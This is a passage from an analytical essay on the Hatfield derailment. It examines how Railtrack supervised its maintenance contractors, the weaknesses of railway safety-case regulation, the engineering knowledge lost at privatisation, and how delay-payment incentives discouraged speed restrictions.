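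These problems may have had little to do with the rail at Welham Green, where Balfour Beatty's own staff did the weekly inspections. The chain there was about as short as contracting out allowed, and the commitment was still not kept. This suggests that subcontracting was not the whole problem. It also makes the evidence about longer chains more worrying, because each extra firm added another commitment for somebody to check.

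### One worker, seven sponsors

The person on the track was at the end of the chain. According to Network Rail, which now owns and runs the Sentinel identity card scheme, the industry has used it since 1999 to make sure that people who work on or near the line have basic competence. Each worker needs a sponsor, a company that has joined the scheme and takes responsibility for the worker under its rules.

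This works well enough if the sponsor is also the worker's only employer, because it will know what training the person has had, how well they work and what hours they have worked. But Cullen found that as many as seven firms could sponsor a single worker's card. Each might assume that another was checking the worker's training. They would not necessarily know about shifts worked for the other firms either, so a person could finish a night's work for one company and start a day's work for another without either company noticing a breach of the limits on working hours.

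The current rules show that this danger is real. Network Rail's *Sentinel Operations update* bars anyone from reporting for duty within 12 hours of working on the line unless one firm, their primary sponsor, has assessed the risk and put controls in place. It also notes an increase in reports of "double-shifting". According to Network Rail's *Our history*, staff can now check a card against a central database almost immediately, and the industry has used the system since 2016 to control access to sites and manage fatigue. Sentinel now has over 100,000 users and more than 1,700 sponsors, close to the numbers Cullen reported, but the railway has better means of keeping track of them.

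Even a valid card with a single sponsor showed fairly little about the quality of the work. Until recently the minimum qualification for holding one was Personal Track Safety, the basic training in staying safe on the railway. This training is essential, but someone can complete it without knowing what gauge corner cracking looks like. Railtrack still depended on the contractor to train its inspectors to recognise such defects and to send the right ones. In 2002 the Investigation Board recommended a national accreditation scheme for rail examiners, modelled on the certificates held by materials testers in other industries.

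### What Railtrack's checks found

Railtrack knew before Hatfield that it might have a problem with its contractors. The HSE had reported on the subject in 1996, and Cullen's evidence included a 1999 review by DuPont, an American chemical company that also sold advice on industrial safety. According to Cullen, Railtrack's own audits found that only about 60% of contractors' work complied with the requirements.

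An audit can mark a job as non-compliant because of a loose bolt or a missing form, so this finding does not mean that 40% of the track was dangerous. Balfour Beatty's reply about its own leaked audit shows how minor some departures can be. But a customer that finds four jobs in ten falling short cannot take its contractors' own monitoring on trust, because the contractors either missed the faults or found them and did not correct them.

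The quality of the checking therefore mattered a great deal, and there were reasons to doubt it. Cullen found contractors inspecting other contractors' work. Another track firm knows what good work looks like, but it might face the same staff shortages and price pressure as the firm it was inspecting, and it might expect that firm to check the inspector's work later. The final report on Hatfield, quoted by Kemp, shows that some of Railtrack's own audit staff lacked the engineering knowledge for the job.

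A made-up example shows why it matters whether bad work and bad checks tend to occur on the same jobs. Suppose that 40% of jobs are deficient and that 40% of checks would miss a fault. The first number comes from the audit figure, on the assumption that every non-compliant job was bad work. The second is invented, since nobody measured it.

Take 100 jobs, of which 40 are bad. If the bad checks fall on the jobs at random, they will cover 40% of the bad jobs, just as they cover 40% of the good ones. The share of all jobs that are both bad and badly checked is then

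0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%.

The checks catch 24 of the 40 bad jobs. Missing 16 is not good, but the checks still remove more than half of the problem.

Now suppose that the same thing causes both failures. A contractor has let too many people go, so a tired gang does the job badly and an overworked supervisor from the same firm signs it off without looking. In the worst case, every bad job gets a bad check, and the share that slips through is

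0.4 × 1 = 0.4, or 40%.

As before, 60 out of 100 checks are sound, but they are all on jobs that were done well anyway, so they catch nothing. The true figure would presumably be somewhere in between. If 70% of the bad jobs got a bad check, for example, 28% of all jobs would be both bad and badly checked.

Adding another check does not necessarily help. If a third layer also fails 40% of the time, the share of jobs missed by all three would fall to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, if the failures are independent, but would stay at 40% if all three layers fail for the same reason. However, an auditor who has good information and spends most of the time on the firms and sites that look worst might miss far fewer than 16 jobs in 100.

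The arithmetic does not measure how much bad work got through on Railtrack's network. But under RT1A, failures in the work and in its monitoring were closer to having a shared cause than to being independent, because the contractor monitored its own work and paid for both out of the same shrinking lump sum. An audit by Railtrack could have been a more independent check, provided Railtrack had enough auditors who understood what they were looking at.

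### Railtrack blames the old contract

Railtrack told Cullen that the old form of contract, RT1A, was at fault. Railtrack was already replacing it with infrastructure maintenance contracts (IMCs), first IMC2 in 1999 and then IMC 2000. Of the 25 maintenance contracts on Hill's list, 11 had started between April 1999 and April 2000. The other 14, including the one for Hatfield, dated from 1994.

The new contracts were supposed to bring Railtrack and its contractors closer together. Railtrack's *2000 annual reconciliation statement* (2000) describes a programme for planning maintenance, renewal and new equipment together, with contractors taking part through IMC 2000. According to Building, IMC 2000 had also begun to move some low-grade renewal work into the maintenance contracts, which would have let maintenance firms replace some of the worn-out track they found. The Independent reported that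 the new contracts set tough standards for quality and deadlines. A Railtrack spokeswoman said that Balfour Beatty could face a large financial penalty or lose its contract if it fell short.

Coucher, however, called the outcome of renewing the RT1A contracts "a real mess". By his account, the contractors could base their renewal bids on what the work had really cost them, for the first time in five years, and prices jumped. The Rail Regulator doubled the penalties at about the same time. In many places Railtrack decided that it could not afford the new lump sums, so it agreed to pay the contractor's costs plus a fee and to carry the risk of penalties itself. Its regions negotiated separately, and only some contracts had special performance terms.

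Paying a contractor's costs removes the worst feature of RT1A, because an extra inspection no longer comes out of the contractor's profit. But the contractor also no longer gains much by working efficiently or keeping the trains on time. Coucher says performance suddenly declined in the summer of 2000 for this reason. Railtrack would have needed to supervise these contracts more closely than the old ones to make sure it was getting the work it paid for.

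Railtrack had a point about RT1A, but the contract form explains only part of what Cullen found. A lump-sum contract does not oblige a company to award work on a Tuesday for a Saturday, or to allow seven firms to sponsor one worker. Nor did RT1A excuse Railtrack from inspecting the work. A customer has more need to check when the contract gives the contractor a reason to skimp on the work, and Railtrack had been a party to these contracts for years. The threat to dismiss a bad contractor could also work only if Railtrack found out about the bad work.

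Cullen concluded that Railtrack's controls over its contractors were inadequate. He discussed how Railtrack awarded and managed contracts but made no specific recommendation about the contract documents, as the transport minister David Jamieson told Parliament in June 2002. Cullen wanted contractors supervised more tightly within six months. The industry missed the deadline, and in May 2002 the Transport Secretary asked the Health and Safety Commission to explain the delay (Hansard, 2002).

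Railtrack had meanwhile drawn up ten principles for maintenance, which Jamieson listed. It would take responsibility for the main engineering decisions, own the information on the condition of its track, take charge of examining the network and decide which work came first. These principles would return decisions about the track to the company that held the safety case, a much larger change than a new way of paying contractors. A week later Lord McIntosh of Haringey, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords that Railtrack had acknowledged that its approach since privatisation was mistaken. As Hansard (2002) records, it had left too many decisions to its contractors and carried out too few inspections of their work.

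## Why an accepted safety case did not reveal the gap

The HSE must have accepted Railtrack's safety case by the end of February 1996, when the two-year grace period for existing operators ended. Yet Railtrack found in its own audits that only about 60% of its contractors' work met the requirements. What Railtrack had to argue about the track in its safety case helps explain how both could be true.

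### The argument for safe track

The argument below is reconstructed from the Regulations and from ministers' accounts of how Railtrack managed its contractors. Railtrack may never have written it in this form. Its claim is that the track is fit for trains to use at the permitted speed.

| Premise | Evidence Railtrack could offer | Assumption underneath |
|---|---|---|
| The standards are adequate | Railway Group Standards and Railtrack's own line standards | The standards cover the ways in which track fails |
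| Contractors must follow the standards | Maintenance contracts and contractor assurance cases | A firm that has agreed to a standard has the people, time and money to meet it |
| Railtrack verifies that contractors follow the standards | Arrangements for audit and inspection | The checks take place, reach the track itself and lead somebody to act |

Railtrack had decent evidence that contractors had to follow the standards, as Strang's answer in Hansard (1998) confirms. But even if the standards were excellent and every contractor had agreed to them, that did not show whether anyone had properly inspected the rail at Welham Green in the previous week. Railtrack needed its own checks to establish whether contractors did what they had agreed to do, and the safety case's argument failed at this step.

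The standards were also open to criticism. The letter of December 1999 had warned that Railtrack's specification was not enough to guard against gauge corner cracking. But Railtrack already had a standard that listed what to do about a defective rail, so gaps in the standards do little to explain why expresses were still running over the defective rail at Hatfield at 115 mph.

Even perfect checks on contractors would have left the safety case's argument incomplete. Railtrack knew that the rail at Welham Green was cracked, had ranked the site as urgent and had ordered new rail. Auditors checking Balfour Beatty might have found inspectors who couldn't recognise the defect, or asked why nobody had slowed the trains, but arranging the replacement was Railtrack's own job. In the argument, Railtrack's role is to check other people's work. The argument also depends on the assumption that Railtrack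 will do its own part once it knows about a problem, which only someone outside Railtrack could test.

### What the inspectors found in 1996

The HSE had closely examined Railtrack's checks more than four years before Hatfield. In the summer of 1995, leaked documents about Railtrack's dealings with its contractors raised safety fears. The Railway Inspectorate responded with its biggest investigation up to then and assigned all 25 of its field inspectors to it, according to The Independent.

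The HSE published the results in early 1996 as *Maintaining a Safe Railway Infrastructure*. Christian Wolmar, the newspaper's transport correspondent, put the work at 2,500 inspector hours in *Railtrack warned over safety*. That averages 100 hours per inspector, or a little under three working weeks, to examine how Railtrack maintained some 16,000 kilometres of route. Although this was a large effort for the Inspectorate, it sampled a fairly small part of the railway.

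The inspectors found no deficiency in Railtrack's safety case, but they found contractors breaking the standards with the agreement of Railtrack staff. Wolmar describes one incident in which a signal was missing after work on the track, and another in which people worked outside the agreed protected area. Railtrack depended on technical audits to monitor its contractors' performance, but the inspectors "found little evidence of technical auditing taking place".

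That is a very direct test of the checking premise. The safety case could describe a sensible system of audits even though the people who looked for the audits found hardly any.

The agreement of Railtrack's staff is in some ways more worrying than the lack of audits. A competent person from Railtrack may notice and object if a contractor breaks a standard on its own, but if that person has already agreed to the breach, the contractor can reasonably say it is doing what its customer wants. An auditor who compares the work with the customer's instructions may then find nothing wrong. The local arrangement replaces the written procedure without anyone having to revise the safety case.

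Some of these departures may have been harmless. A rule written for the whole network may not suit a particular site, and two experienced engineers may have a good reason to do something else. But the safety case depended on the standards as written, so each informal exception slightly widened the difference between how the railway was run and what the HSE had accepted.

Railtrack did not dispute the findings. It said the report put the onus on the company "to make sure everyone works to our laid down safety procedures", and promised to do so. In a written submission to a committee of MPs, apparently from around the same time, Railtrack admitted more bluntly that its line managers had not properly monitored its own activities or its contractors', and had failed to spot breaches of safety standards, The Independent reports.

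At the same hearing, Railtrack's chairman, Robert Horton, told the MPs that collisions and derailments had fallen by a third in a year. Serious accidents are rare enough that a railway can have a good year even when monitoring is poor, and track deteriorates slowly, so inspections mostly affect accidents in later years.

The HSE took a similar view. Vic Coleman, its deputy chief inspecting officer for railways, who led the inquiry, said that standards had not deteriorated since Railtrack's creation and that rail was still by far the safest form of land transport, but he was concerned about the future. He also said that Railtrack was already dealing with many of the problems, so we can't judge from the study how good its checks were by 2000. But the later evidence gives little reason to think that Railtrack had solved them. Cullen, whose evidence included the DuPont review, still judged its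 controls over contractors inadequate in 2001.

A week before the study appeared, the HSE had ordered Railtrack to improve the line outside London's Euston station, a step Wolmar calls unprecedented. A derailment there the previous December had drawn attention to a long-standing lack of maintenance.

### Reading about an audit and going to look for one

The HSE's inspectors may have read the safety case carefully and been right to accept it.

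Suppose a safety case contains the sentence "We audit every maintenance contractor twice a year." A reader at the HSE can ask whether twice a year is often enough, whether the auditors are independent and whether they know anything about track. If the answers are good, the reader has no reason to object to the plan, but the company may not be carrying it out. To find out whether it is, the reader has to ask for the last two audit reports, pick a few findings and visit the places they describe.

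The law made it easy to assess an operator's plan without checking its practice. Under *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, a safety case needed, for most subjects, only as much detail as its assessor required to be satisfied with it. This is reasonable in itself, since an assessor who gets ten thousand pages will probably miss things too. An operator also had to keep its audit reports for three years, with a record of what it had done about them, at an address it had given to the body accepting its safety case. But it did not have to send them to the HSE, so the HSE might not see some of the best evidence about practice unless an inspector asked for it.

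The government had few inspectors working on railway safety. According to Hansard (1996), there were 26 in 1990 and 49 by 1 March 1996, slightly fewer than the year before. Their number had nearly doubled since 1990, but the railway was splitting into dozens of companies, each with documents to examine. The time inspectors spent on safety cases left them less time to spend beside the track.

The HSE also had few good options once it found a problem. The 1994 Regulations gave it no express power to order a revision of a safety case after accepting it. A revision would not have helped much, because the document was fine but people weren't following it. Failing to follow a safety case breached regulation 7, and the HSE could prosecute for that. It could also use its ordinary enforcement powers against particular dangers, as it did outside Euston. The strongest sanction in the scheme was to refuse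 acceptance at the start. This was a credible threat to a small train operator, but refusing Railtrack's safety case would have meant closing almost the entire national network, and everybody involved must have known that the HSE was very unlikely to do that.

### How good the documents were

Railtrack's safety case may have been one of the better railway safety cases. Professor Evans had examined a number of them, and his evidence appears in Chapter 7 of Cullen's second report. A third lacked an element that the law required. Few showed that the arrangements they described were sufficient, and the cases covered interfaces only thinly. Interfaces are the points where the work or equipment of two organisations meets and a risk depends on both.

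The missing elements are surprising because they should have been the easiest fault to catch. Schedule 1 was in effect a checklist that an assessor could compare with each safety case. No company could lawfully operate without an accepted safety case, so somebody had presumably accepted these documents with parts missing.

It is much harder to judge whether safety arrangements are sufficient than to describe them. A company can describe its training course for track inspectors in a page. To show that the course is good enough, it would have to say which defects an inspector needs to recognise, how it tests whether people can recognise them, and what happens to those who fail. An honest attempt to do this might reveal that nobody had thought about gauge corner cracking, an omission that even an accurate description of the course would not expose.

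The weakness on interfaces matters most for a divided railway. Comparing two companies' safety cases cannot reveal a gap between the companies if both documents cover the interface in only a sentence or two.

The law clearly required Railtrack to prove that it could get a safety warning to a train company, but it was much less clear that Railtrack had to prove the same for the contractors inspecting its rails. An operator had to demonstrate adequate arrangements for passing safety information to people "within his undertaking" and to other railway operators. A maintenance contractor was not legally a railway operator. It might count as part of Railtrack's undertaking on a generous reading, but the drafters seem to have had employees in mind. The warning about gauge corner cracking in the winter of 1999-2000 had to go to the contractor inspecting the rails.

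At Welham Green, the most important interface was between inspecting the old rail and fitting the new one. Different contractors did these two jobs, and neither needed a safety case. If Railtrack's safety case did not specify who had to slow the trains when a replacement ran late, an assessor could not have found the omission by comparing it with the contractors' safety cases, because there were none.

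### Whether contractors should have had safety cases too

One obvious remedy was to make contractors write their own safety cases. Cullen's inquiry considered this, as well as joint safety cases shared by several companies.

If contractors had needed a statutory safety case, the HSE would have assessed it directly instead of relying on Railtrack to judge a contractor assurance case. Contractors would also have had a legal duty to follow their own procedures. Without that duty, a contractor that ignored its assurance case broke its contract with Railtrack, and might have broken general safety law if the result was dangerous, but it did not commit the specific offence that Railtrack would have committed by ignoring a safety case.

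The first problem is the number of firms. About 2,000 companies worked on Railtrack's infrastructure, which would have been roughly 40 for each inspector in post in 1996. The law could have been limited to the dozen or so main contractors, but that would have left out the subcontractors and labour agencies, whose work Railtrack could see least. And if many of the railway's existing safety cases were incomplete or unconvincing, there was no particular reason to expect better ones from firms with less experience of writing them.

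More safety cases might also have blurred Railtrack's responsibility. The 1994 Regulations deliberately treated Railtrack as the controller of the line even while a contractor was working on it. If the HSE had accepted a safety case from Balfour Beatty, Railtrack could have said that it was entitled to trust a firm the regulator had approved. A court might not have accepted that argument, but a busy manager would have been tempted to believe it.

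A joint safety case seems closer to what was needed at Welham Green. Railtrack, the maintenance contractor and the renewal contractor would have had to agree in one document who inspects the track, who decides that a rail must be replaced, who finds the time to replace it and who slows the trains if the replacement is late. But the practical objections are considerable. The original maintenance work alone was split into 35 contracts, and the renewal contracts had different boundaries and end dates, so Railtrack would have needed dozens of these documents and would have had to revise them whenever a contract changed hands. It is also unclear whom the HSE would have prosecuted when people did not follow one. Sharing responsibility among three companies could easily have left it as divided as before.

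Cullen preferred accreditation, in which an outside body examines whether a firm is competent to do a certain kind of safety-critical work and certifies it if so. The advantages over multiple safety cases are that the assessors can concentrate on the firm's people and work, need to assess the firm only once for all its customers, and can withdraw the certificate. Railtrack remains responsible for the track, because certifying a firm as competent does not establish that any particular job is safe.

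That last advantage is also accreditation's main limitation. Accreditation might well have caught a maintenance firm whose inspectors had never learned to recognise gauge corner cracking. But it would not have got Railtrack to close the line so that a renewal contractor could fit the new rail, or shown the condition of the curve at Hatfield on the day of the derailment. Somebody still had to supervise the work, and Cullen wanted that supervision tightened as well.

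The government immediately accepted all 74 recommendations in his second report, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. But change was slow, and in July 2003 Network Rail was still reviewing its contractors' assurance cases itself (Hansard, 2003).

### Railtrack loses the power to accept

The government had meanwhile dealt with a different weakness, Railtrack's power to accept the safety cases of its customers, the train operators. Railtrack had a reason to be lenient because it would have lost income by turning an operator away.

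Railtrack could also have had reasons to be strict in the wrong places. Many railway risks depend on both the track and the train. At Ladbroke Grove, where 31 people died, a driver had passed a red signal that was hard to see. The train company could reduce that risk by training its drivers better, and Railtrack could reduce it by paying to make the signal easier to see. Because Railtrack also judged the train company's safety case, it was in a good position to decide that the company should do more. This could happen without any dishonesty, because people tend to find problems more readily in someone else's work than in their own.

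*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* gave the HSE the final decision on every safety case. Railtrack could still recommend that the HSE accept or reject a train operator's safety case, but it first had to get a report from an independent assessment body. Railtrack's own safety case also needed such a report. The HSE could go against Railtrack's recommendation, and could decide without one if Railtrack took too long.

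Several other changes bore on the gap between document and practice:

- An independent body had to audit Railtrack and the train and station operators at least once every 12 months, and the HSE received the reports. Operators also had to send the HSE the reports of their own internal audits.
- The HSE could order an operator to revise an accepted safety case, and had to give reasons.
- A safety case had to explain the methods and assumptions behind its risk assessments, where the 1994 version asked only for the significant findings. It also had to list planned improvements, with dates.
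- Members of the public could ask to see a safety case, apart from confidential or security-sensitive material.

These were real improvements. An annual audit by outsiders would have made it much harder for Railtrack to miss technical audits without the HSE finding out. But the assessment body was not fully independent, because the infrastructure controller hired it. The law also defined an audit as an assessment of whether the management system was adequate. A good auditor would inspect some track to judge that, but a less thorough one could learn a good deal about the system from an office.

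The new Regulations did very little about contractors. A safety case still had to give only "particulars" of how the operator managed other firms' work on its property, and the operator did not have to demonstrate that these arrangements were adequate. The safety case also had to cover records of training and competence, but only for the operator's own employees. This excluded the people inspecting the rail at Welham Green, who did not work for Railtrack. Railtrack had to tell the HSE within seven days if it learned that a train operator was departing from its safety case in a way likely to increase the risk of serious injury, but it had no matching duty when a maintenance contractor departed from its assurance case.

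The timing helps to explain this. John Prescott, the Secretary of State, signed the Regulations on 2 October 2000, fifteen days before the Hatfield derailment, and they came into force on 31 December without being amended in response to it. Under the transitional rules, Railtrack's existing safety case counted as accepted under the new law, and the company had six months to submit a revision with the extra material.

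### Certificates and authorisations

The railway stopped using safety cases in 2006, at least in name. A European directive on railway safety required each member state to adopt a common system, and Britain tidied up its own rules at the same time. Responsibility for rail safety also moved from the HSE to the Office of Rail Regulation on 1 April 2006, which put safety and economic regulation under the same body.

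Under the new rules, a company must have a safety management system, meaning its whole organisation and set of procedures for controlling risk. On the main line, a train operator's system is the basis for its safety certificate, and the system of the infrastructure manager, now Network Rail, is the basis for its safety authorisation. The Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016) calls the new requirement similar to the old one. The regulator can revoke either document, and the holder can't operate without it.

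In practice a company still has to describe its arrangements to a regulator. The main document of Network Rail's *Health & Safety Management System* (2025), which supports its application for certification and authorisation, is 61 pages long. The intended balance of effort changed more. According to the *Second post implementation review of the ROGS* (ROGS are the 2006 Regulations), one aim was to make certification quicker and less bureaucratic, and to redirect inspection towards checking on the ground that operators were controlling their risks. That is close to the lesson of the 1996 study, although cutting paperwork was also a government aim in its own right.

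The European directive was also clearer about contractors than the British Regulations had been. It required the operator's safety management system to control all the risks of its activity, expressly including the use of contractors and the supply of maintenance. Later amendments went further for freight wagons, and the organisation in charge of maintaining them now needs its own certificate. Wagon maintainers therefore face a direct outside check, which Balfour Beatty did not face as a track maintainer.

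The evidence that the new system works is encouraging but not very strong. An independent four-year evaluation, finished in 2010 and cited by the Department for Transport, concluded that the Regulations had met, or were on the way to meeting, most of their objectives. In a 2015 survey, 71% of respondents agreed that the Regulations were working well. But only 56 people or organisations replied, in an industry with about 338 duty holders, and companies may like rules because they are clear and cheap to follow. The survey could not show whether inspectors were finding more of the bad work that the older system had missed.

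RSSB sees a remaining weakness in the 2006 Regulations, which assume that the whole railway will be safe if each duty holder manages its own part safely and co-operates with the others when asked. In RSSB's view, this approach has been effective at well-defined interfaces, such as the one between track and train, but less effective at getting companies to share data and knowledge openly across the industry. A duty to co-operate when asked is of limited use to a company that knows too little about its own track to ask the right question.

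## What Railtrack no longer knew about its own track

By 2000 Railtrack owned the national network, but most of the people who knew the track worked for its contractors, who also held most of the information about its condition.

Gerald Corbett, Railtrack's chief executive from 1997 to 2000, now thinks that selling the maintenance companies was the biggest mistake of privatisation. He launched a memoir in February 2026 (Railnews, 2026) and discussed those years with Wolmar in *Ex Railtrack boss Gerald Corbett explains what happened at ladbroke Grove*. By his count, 20,000 of 30,000 people went to the private contractors, taking with them the expertise in looking after the track and whatever information existed about it. Corbett has an obvious reason to blame the structure he inherited, and he is recalling events from about 25 years ago, but the government's auditors had reached much the same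 view by 2004.

### The engineers who left

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in *Network Rail - Making a Fresh Start* (2004) that many former British Rail engineers had gone to the contractors. People in the industry thought Railtrack offered poor career prospects by comparison. The maintenance contracts were also "closed book", so Railtrack had no clear idea what work it was getting for the fixed price it paid. The report drew partly on interviews that the consultants Mercer had held across the industry.

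A company that contracts out its maintenance can manage with fewer engineers, but it still needs some good ones. If a contractor reports that metal is flaking off a rail but that the damage is only on the surface, somebody at Railtrack has to know that flaking can stop an ultrasonic probe from working, and ask how the contractor can tell what lies underneath. A manager who doesn't know this has little basis for judging whether the report is right.

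At least two managers in the zone that included Hatfield seem to have been in roughly that position. Kemp quotes their answers to investigators from the final report on the derailment. The zone's compliance and engineering manager said he could not follow discussions of track work at Hitchin because they were too technical. The quality standards manager said, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety", although the job description for that post called for "excellent knowledge" of railway engineering safety.

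It would be unfair to put much of the blame on two people who gave frank answers, since Railtrack had appointed a quality standards manager who plainly did not meet the job description. Two interviews can't establish how common the problem was in other zones. But the investigators found these gaps while examining Railtrack's audits, which the company relied on to find out whether contractors were doing the work.

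Corbett was not an engineer either. He had come from Grand Metropolitan, which in his words "sold burgers and Smirnoff". He inherited a plan to run the West Coast Main Line without lineside signals, using a technology that no major railway had adopted. He told Wolmar that he was not in a strong position to call it nonsense. The National Audit Office reported in 2004 that the expected cost of modernising the line had risen from £2.1 billion to about £8 billion. More engineers might not have prevented this mistake, since Corbett says the engineers on the board believed in the plan too.

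### The end of a shared research centre

British Rail had kept much of its specialist knowledge at the Railway Technical Centre in Derby, where all its departments could call on it. Researchers there had studied rolling contact fatigue in the 1970s. Morse lists the research centre's subjects as metallurgy, ultrasonic detection of flaws in rails, the interaction of wheel and rail, brake design and suspension design, nearly all of which are relevant to the Hatfield derailment.

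Privatisation broke up the research centre. Its researchers kept their knowledge, but according to Kemp the new railway had no shared expertise and no forum for discussing problems that crossed company boundaries. Companies also had less reason to pay for research once its benefits were spread among many of them. A firm that worked out why rails were cracking might have saved Railtrack a lot of money without earning much itself. Soon after the derailment, Railway Gazette complained that the industry's web of contracts had not encouraged attention to research, which could conceivably have solved gauge corner cracking.

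### No register of the track

Railtrack also had no central register of its assets and their condition. Corbett says that British Rail had not had one either, and that the Rail Regulator had pressed Railtrack to create one. British Rail could probably manage better without a register because it employed the local engineers who knew the troublesome curves. After 1996 those engineers usually worked for contractors.

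A register would have let Railtrack respond quickly to a warning about cracking. An engineer at headquarters could have looked up every curve of hardened rail with a radius of about 1,500 metres and checked when each one was last tested successfully. Without one, the engineer had to ask each contractor and trust the replies.

According to the National Audit Office's 2004 report, Railtrack's knowledge of its assets had got worse since privatisation. The company did not know what it needed to do to fix problems, what that would cost or what the risks were. In 2002, when the government wanted somebody to take over Railtrack, the poor quality of its data was among the things that put bidders off, and one potential bidder, Swiftrail, dropped out. Network Rail did bid, using estimates based largely on Railtrack's figures, and expected to spend about £4 billion a year on operating, maintaining and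 renewing the network. Five months after taking over, it raised the forecast to more than £6 billion. Some of that increase may have had little to do with the condition of the track, but the error was very large for a forecast of a company's main costs.

Railtrack had meanwhile adopted a strategy called Project Destiny, which Morse's slides appear to date to August 1999. Under it, the company would replace assets only when necessary rather than at a fixed age, a policy that depended on the information it lacked.

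This is a sensible policy for a company with good records. Rails wear out at very different rates, so replacing them all at the same age wastes good rail in some places and leaves bad rail in others. British Rail had estimated that it needed to replace about 800 km of track a year to keep the network in a steady condition. Railtrack had about 32,000 km of track, so at that rate a piece of track would last on average

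32,000 ÷ 800 = 40 years.

The rail at Welham Green lasted five years. A policy of replacing rails by age would have left it in place for decades, and only someone who knew its condition could have decided to replace it early.

If a company does not know the condition of its track, however, replacing assets "when necessary" can easily become waiting until they visibly fail. Jobs also become easier to postpone because there is no rule for when old rail must be replaced. Great North Eastern Railway (GNER), whose train derailed at Hatfield, later alleged that Railtrack had decided to "sweat" its assets and put off replacing them. The Office of the Rail Regulator's *Network Rail Infrastructure Limited -v- Great North Eastern Railway Limited* (2003) records the allegation but states that GNER had not proved it. The rate of track replacement had been falling for 15 years before Hatfield, so the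 decline began under British Rail.

Railtrack already knew that the rail at Welham Green was cracked, so a register would have added nothing vital there. It would have been more useful for finding similar places and for checking what the contractors reported.

### What David Ventry told his colleagues

The number of broken rails rose from 755 in 1997-98 to 937 in 1998-99, according to Morse's slides. The increase is given there as 21%, but it is 24%. More trains were running, which would tend to break more rails, but Railway Gazette reports that breaks per million train-miles were also rising rapidly, on a trend that went back to 1989. Sources disagree about 1999-2000. Hazell gives 952 broken rails, a further rise, while The Independent reported that the number fell that year but stayed much higher than in 1997-98.

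In 1999, apparently in May, David Ventry, Railtrack's head of track, wrote that a key cause of the rise was "the lack of adequate and appropriate maintenance". He warned that track on parts of the network was "heading towards the boundary of acceptability" and that people were widely failing to follow maintenance standards and good practice. He wrote that the balance between commercial drivers and safety was "overwhelmingly towards the commercial".

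These are remarkable things for Railtrack's own head of track to write well over a year before the derailment. His remark about commercial pressure reads at least as much like a criticism of Railtrack as of the contractors who did the maintenance. Morse's slides quote a finding that Ventry alerted senior colleagues to the state of rail maintenance, but Railtrack as an organisation failed to implement and monitor his advice.

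The way Railtrack was organised may be part of the explanation. Ventry was at headquarters, while the zones dealt with the contractors and, according to the National Audit Office's 2004 report, had considerable independence and often their own working practices. People in the zone that included Hatfield seem to have had similar worries. Morse's slides connect its director, Nick Pollard, with a complaint that somebody, presumably the maintenance contractor, was not providing enough resources for the contract. The slides don't make its date clear, but they suggest that both levels of the company knew about the problem.

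Regulators had also raised the problem of broken rails with Railtrack. The HSE served a prohibition order on the company after the rise in broken rails in late 1998 and early 1999. In August 1999 the Rail Regulator, Tom Winsor, called the rise "clear evidence of failing asset management", and a year later he claimed that the excessive level of broken rails was evidence that Railtrack had breached its licence. The Independent reported that Vic Coleman, by then chief inspector of railways, wrote to Corbett about track quality and broken rails at the end of June 2000. The replacement rail had by then been lying beside the Welham Green curve for two months.

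Ventry wrote his letter recommending more checks after staff found and repaired a broken rail 48 miles north of King's Cross in 1999, according to BBC News. At the trial in 2005 he testified that the standards were correct and that following them would have prevented the crash (BBC News, *Hatfield crash 'was preventable'*, 2005). As the former head of track he had reason to defend the standards, but his evidence is consistent with his complaints in 1999 that people weren't following them. To apply a standard on cracked rails, inspectors have to recognise the cracks and auditors have to notice when inspectors miss them, and Railtrack could not count on either group to do so.

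### What it cost to slow a train

The contracts between Railtrack and the train operators help explain Ventry's remark about commercial drivers. According to the Office of the Rail Regulator, they set in advance the compensation for delays, cancellations, interruptions and possessions. Railtrack could therefore owe compensation if it replaced the rail at Welham Green or slowed the trains over it, but would owe none for leaving the rail in place unless it broke.

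A long speed restriction could be especially expensive for Railtrack. If it lasted more than six months and materially affected an operator's trains, it could count as a change to the network, and the operator could then claim lost revenue, which the ordinary delay payments did not cover. The Regulator introduced this rule in 1995 to stop Railtrack avoiding the normal procedure by leaving "temporary" restrictions in place for long periods. The rule was a reasonable protection for operators, but it gave Railtrack another reason to avoid a restriction whose end date it could not predict.

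The contract with GNER required Railtrack to compensate GNER for losses, other than lost revenue, caused by Railtrack's failure to meet its safety obligations. But an operator whose train crossed a cracked rail on time had usually suffered no loss. An industry disputes panel took a similar view of GNER's wider claim in December 2001. It held that any deterioration before the derailment had not affected the running of trains, so it was not a change to the network for which GNER could claim. Both companies appealed against parts of the decision.

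Corbett says that the system kept 300 people busy assigning responsibility for delays, and that a company could make more money by arguing well about delays than by running trains better. Railway 200's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* says that Railtrack scheduled engineering projects to minimise its penalties. The Regulator was also pressing Railtrack to meet annual targets for reducing delays. The National Audit Office's *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* (2000) says that, allowing for traffic growth, maintenance and renewal caused 35% less delay to passengers in the year to September 1999 than in 1995-96. Better planning of the work may explain much of this fall. But imposing fewer speed restrictions than the track needed would also have reduced delays, and the total does not separate this effect from that of better planning.

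The legal penalties for a safety failure were small by comparison, and much less certain. In 2005 a court fined Railtrack's successor £3.5 million for the breaches of safety law discovered after the crash. Hatfield cost Railtrack £733 million in compensation and other expenses, according to Morse's slides.

Suppose that slowing the trains at Welham Green for six months would have cost £1 million in delay payments, a figure invented for illustration. Assuming the restriction would prevent a derailment, it saves money on average when the chance of a derailment is greater than C/L, where C is the cost of the restriction and L is the loss from a derailment.

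- Counting only the fine, C/L is 1/3.5, or about 29%.
- Counting the £733 million, C/L is 1/733, or about 0.14%.

A manager who compared the delay payments only with the fine would not have slowed the trains unless a derailment was fairly likely. With the other costs included, a 1 in 700 chance of derailment would have justified slowing them, even without counting the lives of the people on the train.

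Although the delay payments could easily outweigh the legal sanctions, risking a derailment was not in Railtrack's financial interest. But the payments were predictable and began at once, while the much larger loss from a derailment depended on a probability that Railtrack was badly placed to estimate. In a passage of *East Coast Main Line Disasters* quoted by the North Mymms History Project, Gray writes that the final report described Railtrack as biased towards decisions driven by performance.

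### Why the rails were cracking

Better inspection might have caught the cracked rail at Welham Green, but it would not have explained why a five-year-old rail had cracked. Kemp argues that the official inquiry focused too much on how Railtrack and Balfour Beatty managed the rail and barely addressed why normal trains were cracking it. He attributes the cracking to a series of separate decisions about trains and track, none of which was intended to affect rail fatigue.

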